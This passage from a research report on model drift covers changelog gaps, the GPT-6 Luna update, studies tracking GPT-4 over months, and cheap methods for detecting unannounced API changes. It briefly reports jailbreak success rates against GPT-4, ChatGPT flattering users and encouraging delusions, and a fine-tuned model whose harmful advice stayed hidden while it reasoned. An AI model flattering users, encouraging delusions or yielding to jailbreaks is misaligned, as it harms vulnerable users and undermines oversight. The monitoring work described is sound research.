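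- 6 August: the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- 7 August: better use of the information in attached documents.
- 21 August: a better sense of the user's local time.
- 14 September: an end to automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes.
- 16 October: faster responses from GPT-6 Pro, better use of tools, and several agents working on parts of a task in parallel.

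Only the August change to Sol is clearly a new version of a model. The September change concerned the router. Subscribers who had relied on ChatGPT to switch to longer reasoning for hard questions now had to choose a reasoning option themselves. Their answers could get worse without any change to the weights, and a list of model versions would not include this change.

### GPT-6 Luna, 7 to 29 October 2026

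People who use ChatGPT on the free plan, on the cheaper Go plan or without an account get GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI announced the model for ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 7 October 2026 and began giving it to Free and Go users the next day. It updated the model on 29 October, 22 days after the announcement.

OpenAI was already using the name GPT-6 Luna in Work, Codex and the API, where it had launched the model on 22 September and soon fixed its handling of images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its system cards, lists an "October 2026 update" for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and a separate addendum for Luna's 29 October version. What "GPT-6 Luna" could refer to therefore changed three times within 37 days of the launch, through the image fix, the October chat version and the 29 October update.

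Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reported from OpenAI's release notes that the company made the last update to get more concise answers and less flattery. On the Plus and Pro plans, the new version was only a fallback for people who had used up their GPT-6 messages.

The safety addendum that OpenAI published the same day has a less flattering comparison. According to Infobae (2026), the updated Luna made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, but gives figures for answer length and for its tests on health questions:

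| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, characters | 3,361 | 2,970 | −12% |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

All five health scores fell. Some loss is unsurprising, since shorter answers have less room for the details that graders look for. But the main HealthBench score fell even though it is corrected for length. Unless that correction is too weak, the answers got slightly worse as well as shorter.

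The drop on MentalHealthBench is also probably more than chance. The addendum gives a standard error (a measure of how much a score would vary between repeated tests) of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's score is equally uncertain and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.97² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.37.

The 3.05-point drop is 2.2 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. The one-point fall on HealthBench Professional is much less convincing because it comes without a standard error.

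The update may still have been good for users. People may well learn more from a short answer they finish than from a long one they skim, and flattery can do harm that health tests don't measure. According to Infobae, the technology site Mixed complained that OpenAI's release note had no example conversations or comparative results on flattery, so outsiders could quantify the losses but not the intended reduction in flattery.

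OpenAI disclosed this update unusually well, though. It gave both versions a date and published test results, including unfavourable ones, on the day of the update. It had been slower a year earlier. On 3 October 2025, it changed how GPT-5 Instant handled users in distress, but it did not publish tests of the old and new versions until 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI claimed that the change reduced responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted by 65% to 80%.

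Where the information appears still affects what readers learn. Tom's Guide used the release notes and reported the shorter, less flattering answers, but not the factual errors. Infobae used the addendum and reported the errors in its opening paragraph. Free users, who couldn't go back to an older version, could have formed quite different impressions of the update depending on which article they read.

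### System prompts and API names

Anthropic publishes the text of the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI publishes Grok's in a public repository. These are more informative than release notes because anyone can compare the texts from two dates and find each altered word. OpenAI only summarises such changes in its *Model Release Notes*, where it identifies two of the 18 changes as changes to a system prompt. One, on 12 May 2025, revised GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. The other gave GPT-5.2 a new personality.

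A collection of published prompts covers only one part of the system. New weights, a different router, stricter safety classifiers and a cut in thinking time would all leave the prompts unchanged. The number of revisions is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changed, since a corrected comma and a new rule on self-harm each count as one. Comparing a count of prompt revisions for Claude or Grok with OpenAI's 18 would therefore make little sense.

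A published prompt is also useful only if it is the one in use. xAI said that rogue employees made changes to Grok's prompt in 2025, and a record of approved prompts would not have included those changes.

In the API, how often a model changes under the same name depends largely on whether the developer points its aliases to new models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Software that requested that name throughout would have switched models nine times, about once every two months, without a change to its own code. DeepSeek documented these in-place updates, so they were not silent.

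Anthropic also used to point its existing aliases to new models, but the names of its newer models are fixed, so customers get a new model only by requesting its new name. The same ten releases would count as nine in-place updates under DeepSeek's policy and none under Anthropic's current one.

OpenAI has offered both aliases and dated model names. When it updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, it made the new version available in the API straight away as chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias that it moved to newer snapshots. It planned to add the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". Until then, developers who wanted the new behaviour had to use an alias whose underlying model could change again.

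### Why the true number is higher

A changelog gives only a minimum count of changes, and OpenAI's own documents show that its changelog misses some. The *Model Release Notes* leave out the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also later compared the October version of GPT-5 Instant with one it dated 15 August 2025, eight days after GPT-5's launch, but the notes have no entry for that date. OpenAI may have announced that version elsewhere, but a count based on the notes alone would miss it.

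The notes also have no launch entries for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, three of OpenAI's ten top-tier releases since February 2025, so they could easily omit small adjustments. The ChatGPT release notes are no more complete. At the end of October 2026, their entry for October 29 mentioned larger usage allowances for some subscribers but not the Luna update.

Other changes became public only because something went wrong. OpenAI did not list the June 2025 snapshot of o4-mini when it deployed it, and readers learned of it from the notice of its withdrawal. Three of GPT-5.2's five changes come from a single entry, which reported that OpenAI had repaired the Extended setting. If the January cut had gone as planned, OpenAI might never have listed it, and GPT-5.2 would appear to have changed only twice.

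OpenAI also wrote in that entry that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models, based on ongoing experiments. Yet the only dated adjustments in 25 months of notes are those of January and February 2026. Either OpenAI made no others or, more plausibly, it did not list them. Only five of the 18 listed changes explicitly concern a system prompt or thinking time, which also suggests that changes outside the weights often go unrecorded.

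The size of the gap will differ between developers. If a developer makes N changes and lists a share d of them, its changelog contains

n = d × N.

Suppose two developers each make 20 changes in a year, and one lists 16 of them in its changelog while the other lists 2. A reader who relied on the changelogs would conclude that the more open developer changed its products eight times as often, when both made the same number of changes. Comparisons over time have the same problem, since a developer that starts listing more of its changes will appear to be making more of them.

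For example, OpenAI listed no in-place changes to GPT-5.1 during its 119 days in ChatGPT, but five to GPT-5.2 in 82 days. GPT-5.1 may have been more stable, or OpenAI may have changed it without listing the changes. We cannot tell which from the notes.

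## What did studies that followed models over months find?

Outsiders can look for changes missing from the changelogs by asking a model the same questions on two dates and comparing the answers. Any measured difference is called behaviour drift, whatever its cause. The best-known study of this kind reported very large differences, but critics soon showed that much of the largest difference came from the study's choice of questions.

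### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March to June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They sent the same questions to each version through the API, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, which makes answers nearly repeatable. The revised paper has eight tasks, seven of which appear here:

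| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change in GPT-3.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | +26.6 |
| Counting "happy numbers", 500 questions | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | +17.6 |
| Sensitive requests, 100 questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | +6 |
| Opinion survey, 1,506 questions | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | +2 |
| Programming, 50 problems | Code passes as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | −20 |
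| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | almost −9 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | −0.8 |

On the eighth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two points.

The two models often changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 got worse at both kinds of maths problem while GPT-3.5 got better, and the reverse happened on the Wikipedia questions. Some of GPT-4's changes were probably deliberate. The June version answered fewer sensitive requests, both on their own and with a well-known jailbreak added (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive requests in March and 31% in June.

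Comparing only accuracy scores would have missed many of the changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different in June. If every change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, 8.2% of the answers became wrong and 4.0% became right. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers, but its score fell by less than a point.

Chance explains only a small part of the change in GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the survey twice on each version, and 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers differed.

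### Why the fall in prime-number accuracy shrank

The most widely noticed result came from the first version of the paper, which tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a test like this rewards a model for always giving the same answer. A version that says "prime" to every number would score 100%, and one that says "composite" to every number would score 0%, though neither can tell the two kinds apart. If the test also included 500 composites, both would score 50%.

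The two Princeton computer scientists then tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers of their own. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's default guess had changed and that both versions were bad at telling primes from composites.

The revised paper added 500 composites, which is why its figures are 84.0% and 51.1%. With equal numbers of each kind, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on primes and the accuracy on composites. If the March model did as well on the primes as before, its score on the composites follows:

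(97.6% + c) / 2 = 84.0%, so c = 70.4%.

For June, the revised paper's own breakdown gives the composite score.

| GPT-4 version | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% (inferred) | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

GPT-4's June results on the prime numbers are the same in both versions of the paper. The large apparent drop in accuracy shrank because the June model got credit on the new questions for answering "composite".

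The March model's 70% on composites seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it nearly always guessed "prime". This is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites. They removed every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all the composites in that range, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A person who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The score is therefore not evidence that the model could do more than check the last digit, though it doesn't prove that the model relied on that method.

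Chen, Zaharia and Zou examined the March model's written reasoning for eight numbers. They judged the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven cases. Narayanan and Kapoor were less impressed by the same kind of reasoning, because the model listed the possible divisors and then stated, without doing any division, that none of them divided the number.

The revision added a happy-number task, which is better evidence of a real change. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range, so it could not score well by always answering "yes" or "no". When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June. When the prompt did ask for it, the score fell from 83.6% in March to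 35.2% in June, because the June version skipped the working and gave only a final answer.

### Code that failed because of its formatting

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection concerned the programming test, in which researchers asked for code only and submitted each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but the marks stop the program from running. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the model's "attempt to be more helpful counted against it".

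In the revision, Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the non-code text from the answers and reran the tests. The March version still solved 26 of the 50 problems, but the June version solved 35, up from 5 in the original tests. GPT-4's code had apparently improved, although a gain of nine problems out of 50 could be partly due to chance.

Formatting also favoured the June version in one test. GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because LangChain, the software that ran the searches, required replies in a fixed format that the March version did not follow. In one example, the March version found the right answer but LangChain returned an error. The rise is therefore not a reliable measure of how much GPT-4 improved at research.

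The authors replied in the revised paper that the formatting failure still matters, because ignoring a request for code only causes problems for anyone whose software uses the output. They also added tests of how well GPT-4 followed simple instructions. When they asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets but generally capitalised the first letter, so a program that searched for the exact text would fail nearly every time.

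The two sides came to agree on most points. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June model skipped the step-by-step working, and warned that such changes can break products. Matei Zaharia, one of the study's authors, confirmed that he and his colleagues were not claiming that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse. In an October 2023 presentation, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capabilities. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it became less capable.

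### A comparison of two dated versions

The study compared the March and June models, which OpenAI offered as separate, openly dated snapshots, so it did not measure a silent change within one version. Later papers sometimes miss this. Chishti and colleagues, for instance, say the fall in working code from 52% to 10% happened "without any version change".

The distinction matters less to customers who used an alias, since they got the June behaviour as soon as OpenAI pointed the alias to the June version. The study shows how much a model's behaviour could change at such a switch, but it can't show how often OpenAI changed a model without telling anyone.

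### Earlier tests of commercial APIs

The same research group had already studied services that offered customers no dated versions to choose between. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial APIs for recognising speech, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text, from providers including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They ran 36 combinations of an API and a dataset in spring 2020 and again a year later, and accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12.

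This finding is the source of the claim that a third of machine-learning APIs changed significantly. However, the figure is a third of the combinations of an API and a dataset, and one API could account for several of them. The threshold for a significant change was also low, at one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the changes were between one and three points, but a few were much larger. IBM's speech recogniser lost seven points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to mistake "four" for "five". Google's gained more than 20 points on another set.

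*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 2022 and to 63 combinations, and found that performance had shifted in more than 60% of them. The increase from a third does not mean that providers had begun to update more often, because *HAPI* covered a longer period and more varied tasks.

These services also changed many more answers than the shifts in their accuracy suggest. From 2020 to 2021, IBM's accuracy on one set of spoken digits rose by four percentage points, but more than a fifth of its predictions changed. On the same set, the confidence scores from Microsoft's speech recogniser rose by about 30% while its accuracy fell slightly. A business that sent low-confidence cases to a human would have sent fewer after the update, even though the recogniser made more mistakes.

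The researchers attribute these differences to updates because the test data stayed the same. This inference is safer for a classifier than for a chatbot, since a classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time. But two measurements a year apart can't distinguish one large update from dozens of small ones.

### Prompts that get worse after an update

Customers often spend a lot of time finding wording that works with a particular model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested how well such wording still works after an update. The researchers asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts and two datasets, one of 1,000 comments and one of 174 discussions on the programming site GitHub, and set the temperature to zero.

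One study treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave ten pairs and 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons (58.8%), and in 33 of those 47 it fell by more than 5%.

The headline figure overstates what a typical customer would have faced, because it includes jumps over several models. Accuracy fell in 16 of the 32 comparisons between consecutive models. Only one of the ten pairs of models was an update that customers received through an alias, when gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March 2023 snapshot to the June one. Accuracy fell in three of the eight comparisons for that pair. One of these falls was large, from 76.7% to 67.1%, while another was a difference of two discussions out of 174.

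The same update can improve a model's results with one prompt and worsen them with another. The 9.6-point fall occurred with a prompt that simply told the model to classify a comment. When the prompt also included two examples, the score on the same comments rose from 73.3% to 77.4% after the same update. So developers cannot tell from general test scores or another customer's experience whether an update will make their own application better or worse.

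In nearly 88% of the comparisons where accuracy improved, the newer model got at least one answer wrong that the older one had got right. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether these were borderline cases by giving a model each comment 20 times at a higher temperature and measuring how much its answers varied. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the answers did not vary. Most of the new errors were therefore consistent, and a customer could not fix them by asking again.

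### The same name, weeks or months apart

More recent studies have tested a model again under the same name, which is closer to what most users experience.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who describe delusions or conspiracy theories. They used 14 opening messages and continued each conversation for 20 turns, with a second AI model playing the user. They compared their API tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same openings, taken from an existing benchmark called SpiralBench. GPT-5 graded the conversations for this comparison.

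In August, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October, helpful behaviour was more common than harmful behaviour by a similar factor. The balance for the older chatgpt-4o-latest stayed roughly the same, which makes the result more convincing, because a change in the grader or the simulated user would probably have affected both models.

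The October tests used only one conversation per opening, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a new version is a much more likely explanation than chance for a reversal this large. The tests ran around the time of OpenAI's distress update to GPT-5 Instant, and gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias, so the model behind it can change. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version remained the same, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They may have measured an update that OpenAI had announced.

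A change under a dated name would be more serious, since customers choose those names to avoid changes. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have found one in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Liu used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers, while a program learned which styles of answer the judge preferred. Liu then measured how far the preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, counting anything above 0.5 as strong. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu called a silent update "the only plausible explanation".

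The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could have been serving a different model. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June, requesting the same snapshot through another reseller, the effect was back at 1.25 over five runs. These results could come from an update that OpenAI reversed within weeks or from a fault at the first reseller. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because a judge with different preferences would normally produce a small number that varied between runs. A program that had stopped learning would produce zero every time. Liu had excluded another GPT-4o result from the same paper as a data artefact because its scores were all zero.

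*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) more carefully compares a model's answers to moral questions in June and August. The model identifier, the most specific one the provider offered, stayed the same, as did the fixed text around each question, apart from date and version stamps. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score might not have shown the drift. The model also began refusing two veterinary questions.

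The paper attributes the differences to the serving layer, which is plausible given how the model's use of extended reasoning changed. In June, the model used extended reasoning in 59% of the repeated runs. In a later attempt to recreate that setup at the highest effort setting, it used extended reasoning in every run but produced only about 80% as much of it. The provider may have changed how the system decides when to use extended reasoning without changing the weights.

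### Testing every day

Comparing a model on two dates can miss a change made between them. Someone who tested GPT-5.2's Extended setting at the start of January 2026 and again in mid-February would probably have found no difference, because OpenAI had already reversed an accidental cut in the setting's thinking time.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The questions covered the candidates, the likely result and the models' apparent political beliefs, in varied formats. Testing this often lets researchers date a change to within a day or two, see whether it lasted, and compare it with the usual day-to-day variation.

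Refusals are harder to track over time because the way models refuse has changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that detected changes in refusals by repeatedly testing models with more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. Some models now give a partial or evasive answer where they once refused openly. If a developer made that switch, a simple count of refusals would fall even though users were getting no more information than before.

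Frequent testing sometimes finds mostly small changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou cite ChatLog, a 2023 project that automatically recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%. Their own figures are larger but come from tasks on which GPT-4's response to instructions had changed, so those figures are a poor guide to the average task.

### What a reliable comparison needs

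*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed several of these studies, including the two on ChatGPT from 2023 and 2026, and found that none reports the smallest change it could detect. To fix this, the paper proposes methods from laboratory measurement. Researchers would test an unchanged model twice to measure how much results vary by chance, then test a model changed by a known amount to check that the method detects the change. They would also measure how much of the noise comes from the model and how much from the grader. If they found no change, they would report how large a change the test could have missed.

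The first of these checks is cheap, and it shows how many questions a study needs. If two runs of an unchanged model disagree on a share r of n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most

√(r / n).

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured 7% disagreement for GPT-3.5. At that rate, the standard error with 50 questions is up to 3.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point difference. With 1,506 questions it is 0.7 points, and even a two-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Disagreement varies with the model and the task, so each study has to measure its own. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures it for GPT-4o mini and for a Llama model on a local computer, running each prompt 20 to 30 times. The local model is a useful comparison because no provider can update it.

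Repeating a biased test doesn't correct the bias, however. Running the all-primes test a thousand times would have increased confidence in the same misleading result. The questions have to include cases where the model's usual answer is wrong, and the scoring has to separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

The researcher also has to record the reasoning setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it harmful. As long as the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan deliberately altered a single small model, so the effect may not occur in commercial products. If it does, a cut in thinking time could expose a problem that earlier safety tests had missed.

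| Study | Interval | What stayed fixed | Check on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | 3 months | Each of two dated snapshots | Opinion survey run twice on each GPT-3.5 version |
| Ma and colleagues | 18 months | Each of five named models | Temperature zero, and 20 repeats to measure consistency |
| Kirgis and colleagues | About 2 months | Only the alias | A second model for comparison |
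| Liu | About 4 weeks | Snapshot name, but not the reseller in the final test | Eight runs on each of the first two dates |
| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* | June to August | Most specific identifier available | Repeated runs |
| 2024 election study | About 4 months | The survey, across model updates | Near-daily repeats |

The right study design depends on the question. For comparing two known versions, the revised study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou and the one by Ma and colleagues are both sound enough to show that behaviour changed, though neither measures chance variation on every task. Kirgis and colleagues show convincingly that a model alias began to behave differently, but not that the change was unannounced.

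There is less evidence of models changing under a fixed name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* is the best of these studies on this question because it kept the identifier and the surrounding text nearly constant and looked at several measures separately, but it compares only two periods. To show how often such changes happen, researchers would have to repeat a test like this every few days on many models, which is expensive with long questionnaires and human graders.

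## How can outsiders detect unannounced changes, and how many have they found?

Since 2024, researchers have developed tests cheap enough to repeat daily or even hourly. Some need only a one-letter prompt and the first token of the answer. Researchers have used these tests to monitor about two hundred commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider at one API address) and found dozens of shifts that providers had not explained.

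### Comparing two sets of answers

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its possible answers to a prompt form a probability distribution. If this distribution is P in January and Q in February, outsiders see only samples from each and have to judge whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor assumes that P = Q and rejects that assumption only if the samples differ more than chance would usually allow.

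The test checks for a change over time if the first sample comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date. If the sample comes from a trusted copy of the model instead, the test checks whether the host is serving the model it advertises, and a host can fail that test for years without changing anything.

An auditor can use a permutation test to find out how large a difference chance would produce. The auditor pools the two sets of samples, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and measures the difference, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one. A small p-value means that a random split would rarely produce such a large difference.

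At the usual 5% threshold, one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. Someone who tested an endpoint every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter rule.

### Repeated benchmarks

The simplest way to monitor a model is to give it the same test repeatedly. A project called DailyBench did this with five models, four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

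To compare methods, they used a smaller exam of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. Asking every question once an hour would still cost $332 a year for one endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Multiple-choice marks also discard most of the information that the answers give about a model, since a model that switches from one wrong answer to another gets the same mark.

### Model equality testing

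Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare the text itself. In their main experiments, they asked a model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They scored the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token. From these scores they calculated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

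MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose two continuations from the same set share 12 tokens on average, but two from different sets share only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test typically caught about three in four changes that quantized a model or added a hidden statistical watermark to its text (median power 77.4%). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

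*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results for the same method. On quantized versions of smaller models, the method's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what chance alone would give at a 5% threshold. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, so an auditor could easily mistake a software difference for a swapped model.

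*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system built for continuous use. Every few hours it sends 800 requests, each only a few tokens long, converts the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text), and compares them with an earlier set. The system adds up the evidence from successive comparisons and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold, so a single low p-value does not trigger an alarm.

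Leshin and colleagues tried it on a model they hosted themselves. The method detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower precision at the first check after each change. Detecting a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks.

### Log-probability tracking

Along with each token, some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely alternatives, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to them. For example, a probability of 61% has a log probability of about −0.5. A one-token answer therefore provides between 5 and 20 precise numbers, while the token alone shows only which alternative the model produced.

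Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", request one token, and record these numbers. They repeat this N times before and N times after a possible change, then average the readings for each token. If a token is missing from one reading, they give it the lowest value in that reading. Their statistic S is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|,

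where n is the number of tokens and ā_i is the average log probability of token i.

Here is a made-up example with two tokens and three readings on each side:

| Reading | "Hello", before | "Hi", before | "Hello", after | "Hi", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.84 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −0.80 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.04 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.84 |

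The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.16 for "Hi", so S = (0.10 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.13. In ordinary probabilities, "Hello" fell from about 61% to 55% and "Hi" rose from 37% to 43%.

There are 20 ways to split six readings into two groups of three. Only the true split and its mirror image give a value as high as 0.13, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. That isn't convincing, and no result could be convincing with only three readings on each side. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 possible splits, and an equally clean separation would have a p-value of about 0.001%. In practice, the researchers use a random sample of the splits.

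The main drawback is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers, and only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for the other endpoints, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

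A near-tie makes a prompt sensitive because of how temperature works. If two tokens have scores that differ by a gap g, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T)).

Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.01. The effect depends on the original gap and the temperature T:

| Gap before and after | T = 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0.01 | 50% to 50.2% | 50% to 73% | 50% to 99.995% |
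| 1, then 1.01 | 73.1% to 73.3% | 100% both times | 100% both times |

At a temperature near zero, the model splits evenly between two answers to the tied prompt before the update and almost always gives the same answer after it. Its answer to the untied prompt stays the same, so that prompt doesn't reveal the update. At a temperature of 1, the mix of answers to either prompt changes so little that detecting the update would take hundreds of thousands of samples.

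The paper's general result shows the same pattern. For two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test is proportional to

P(1 − P) / T².

As the temperature T drops, the ratio grows without limit if two tokens tie exactly, because P(1 − P) stays at 1/4 while T² shrinks. If one token leads, P(1 − P) falls exponentially, faster than T² shrinks, so the ratio goes to zero.

Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and noise from batching and different chips can tip a near-tie either way. The researchers sent each of 20,000 short prompts three times at zero temperature and kept those that produced more than one first token. They found between 105 and 1,182 of these border inputs, depending on the model.

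They then sampled each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check sampled five prompts three times each, giving 15 one-token answers. If a prompt that used to give two different answers now always gives the same one, the model has probably changed.

### Sensitivity and cost

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models (models whose weights the developer publishes) with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 examples. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them.

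The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

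The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking costs far less than the other methods, but its lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the intervals overlap. It was much better at finding small changes, detecting the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, the smallest amount tested. The algebra questions reliably detected deletions when a sixteenth of the weights were gone, and model equality testing did so only when half were.

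For $0.14 a year, an auditor gets only one reading an hour, so comparing ten readings with another ten takes 20 hours.

B3IT scored 0.90 on an extended version of the benchmark with nine models and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text, model equality testing at zero temperature, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

All these scores come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, with simulated traffic from other users. They are good evidence of how the methods rank, but accuracy on a large commercial service could be quite different.

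### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
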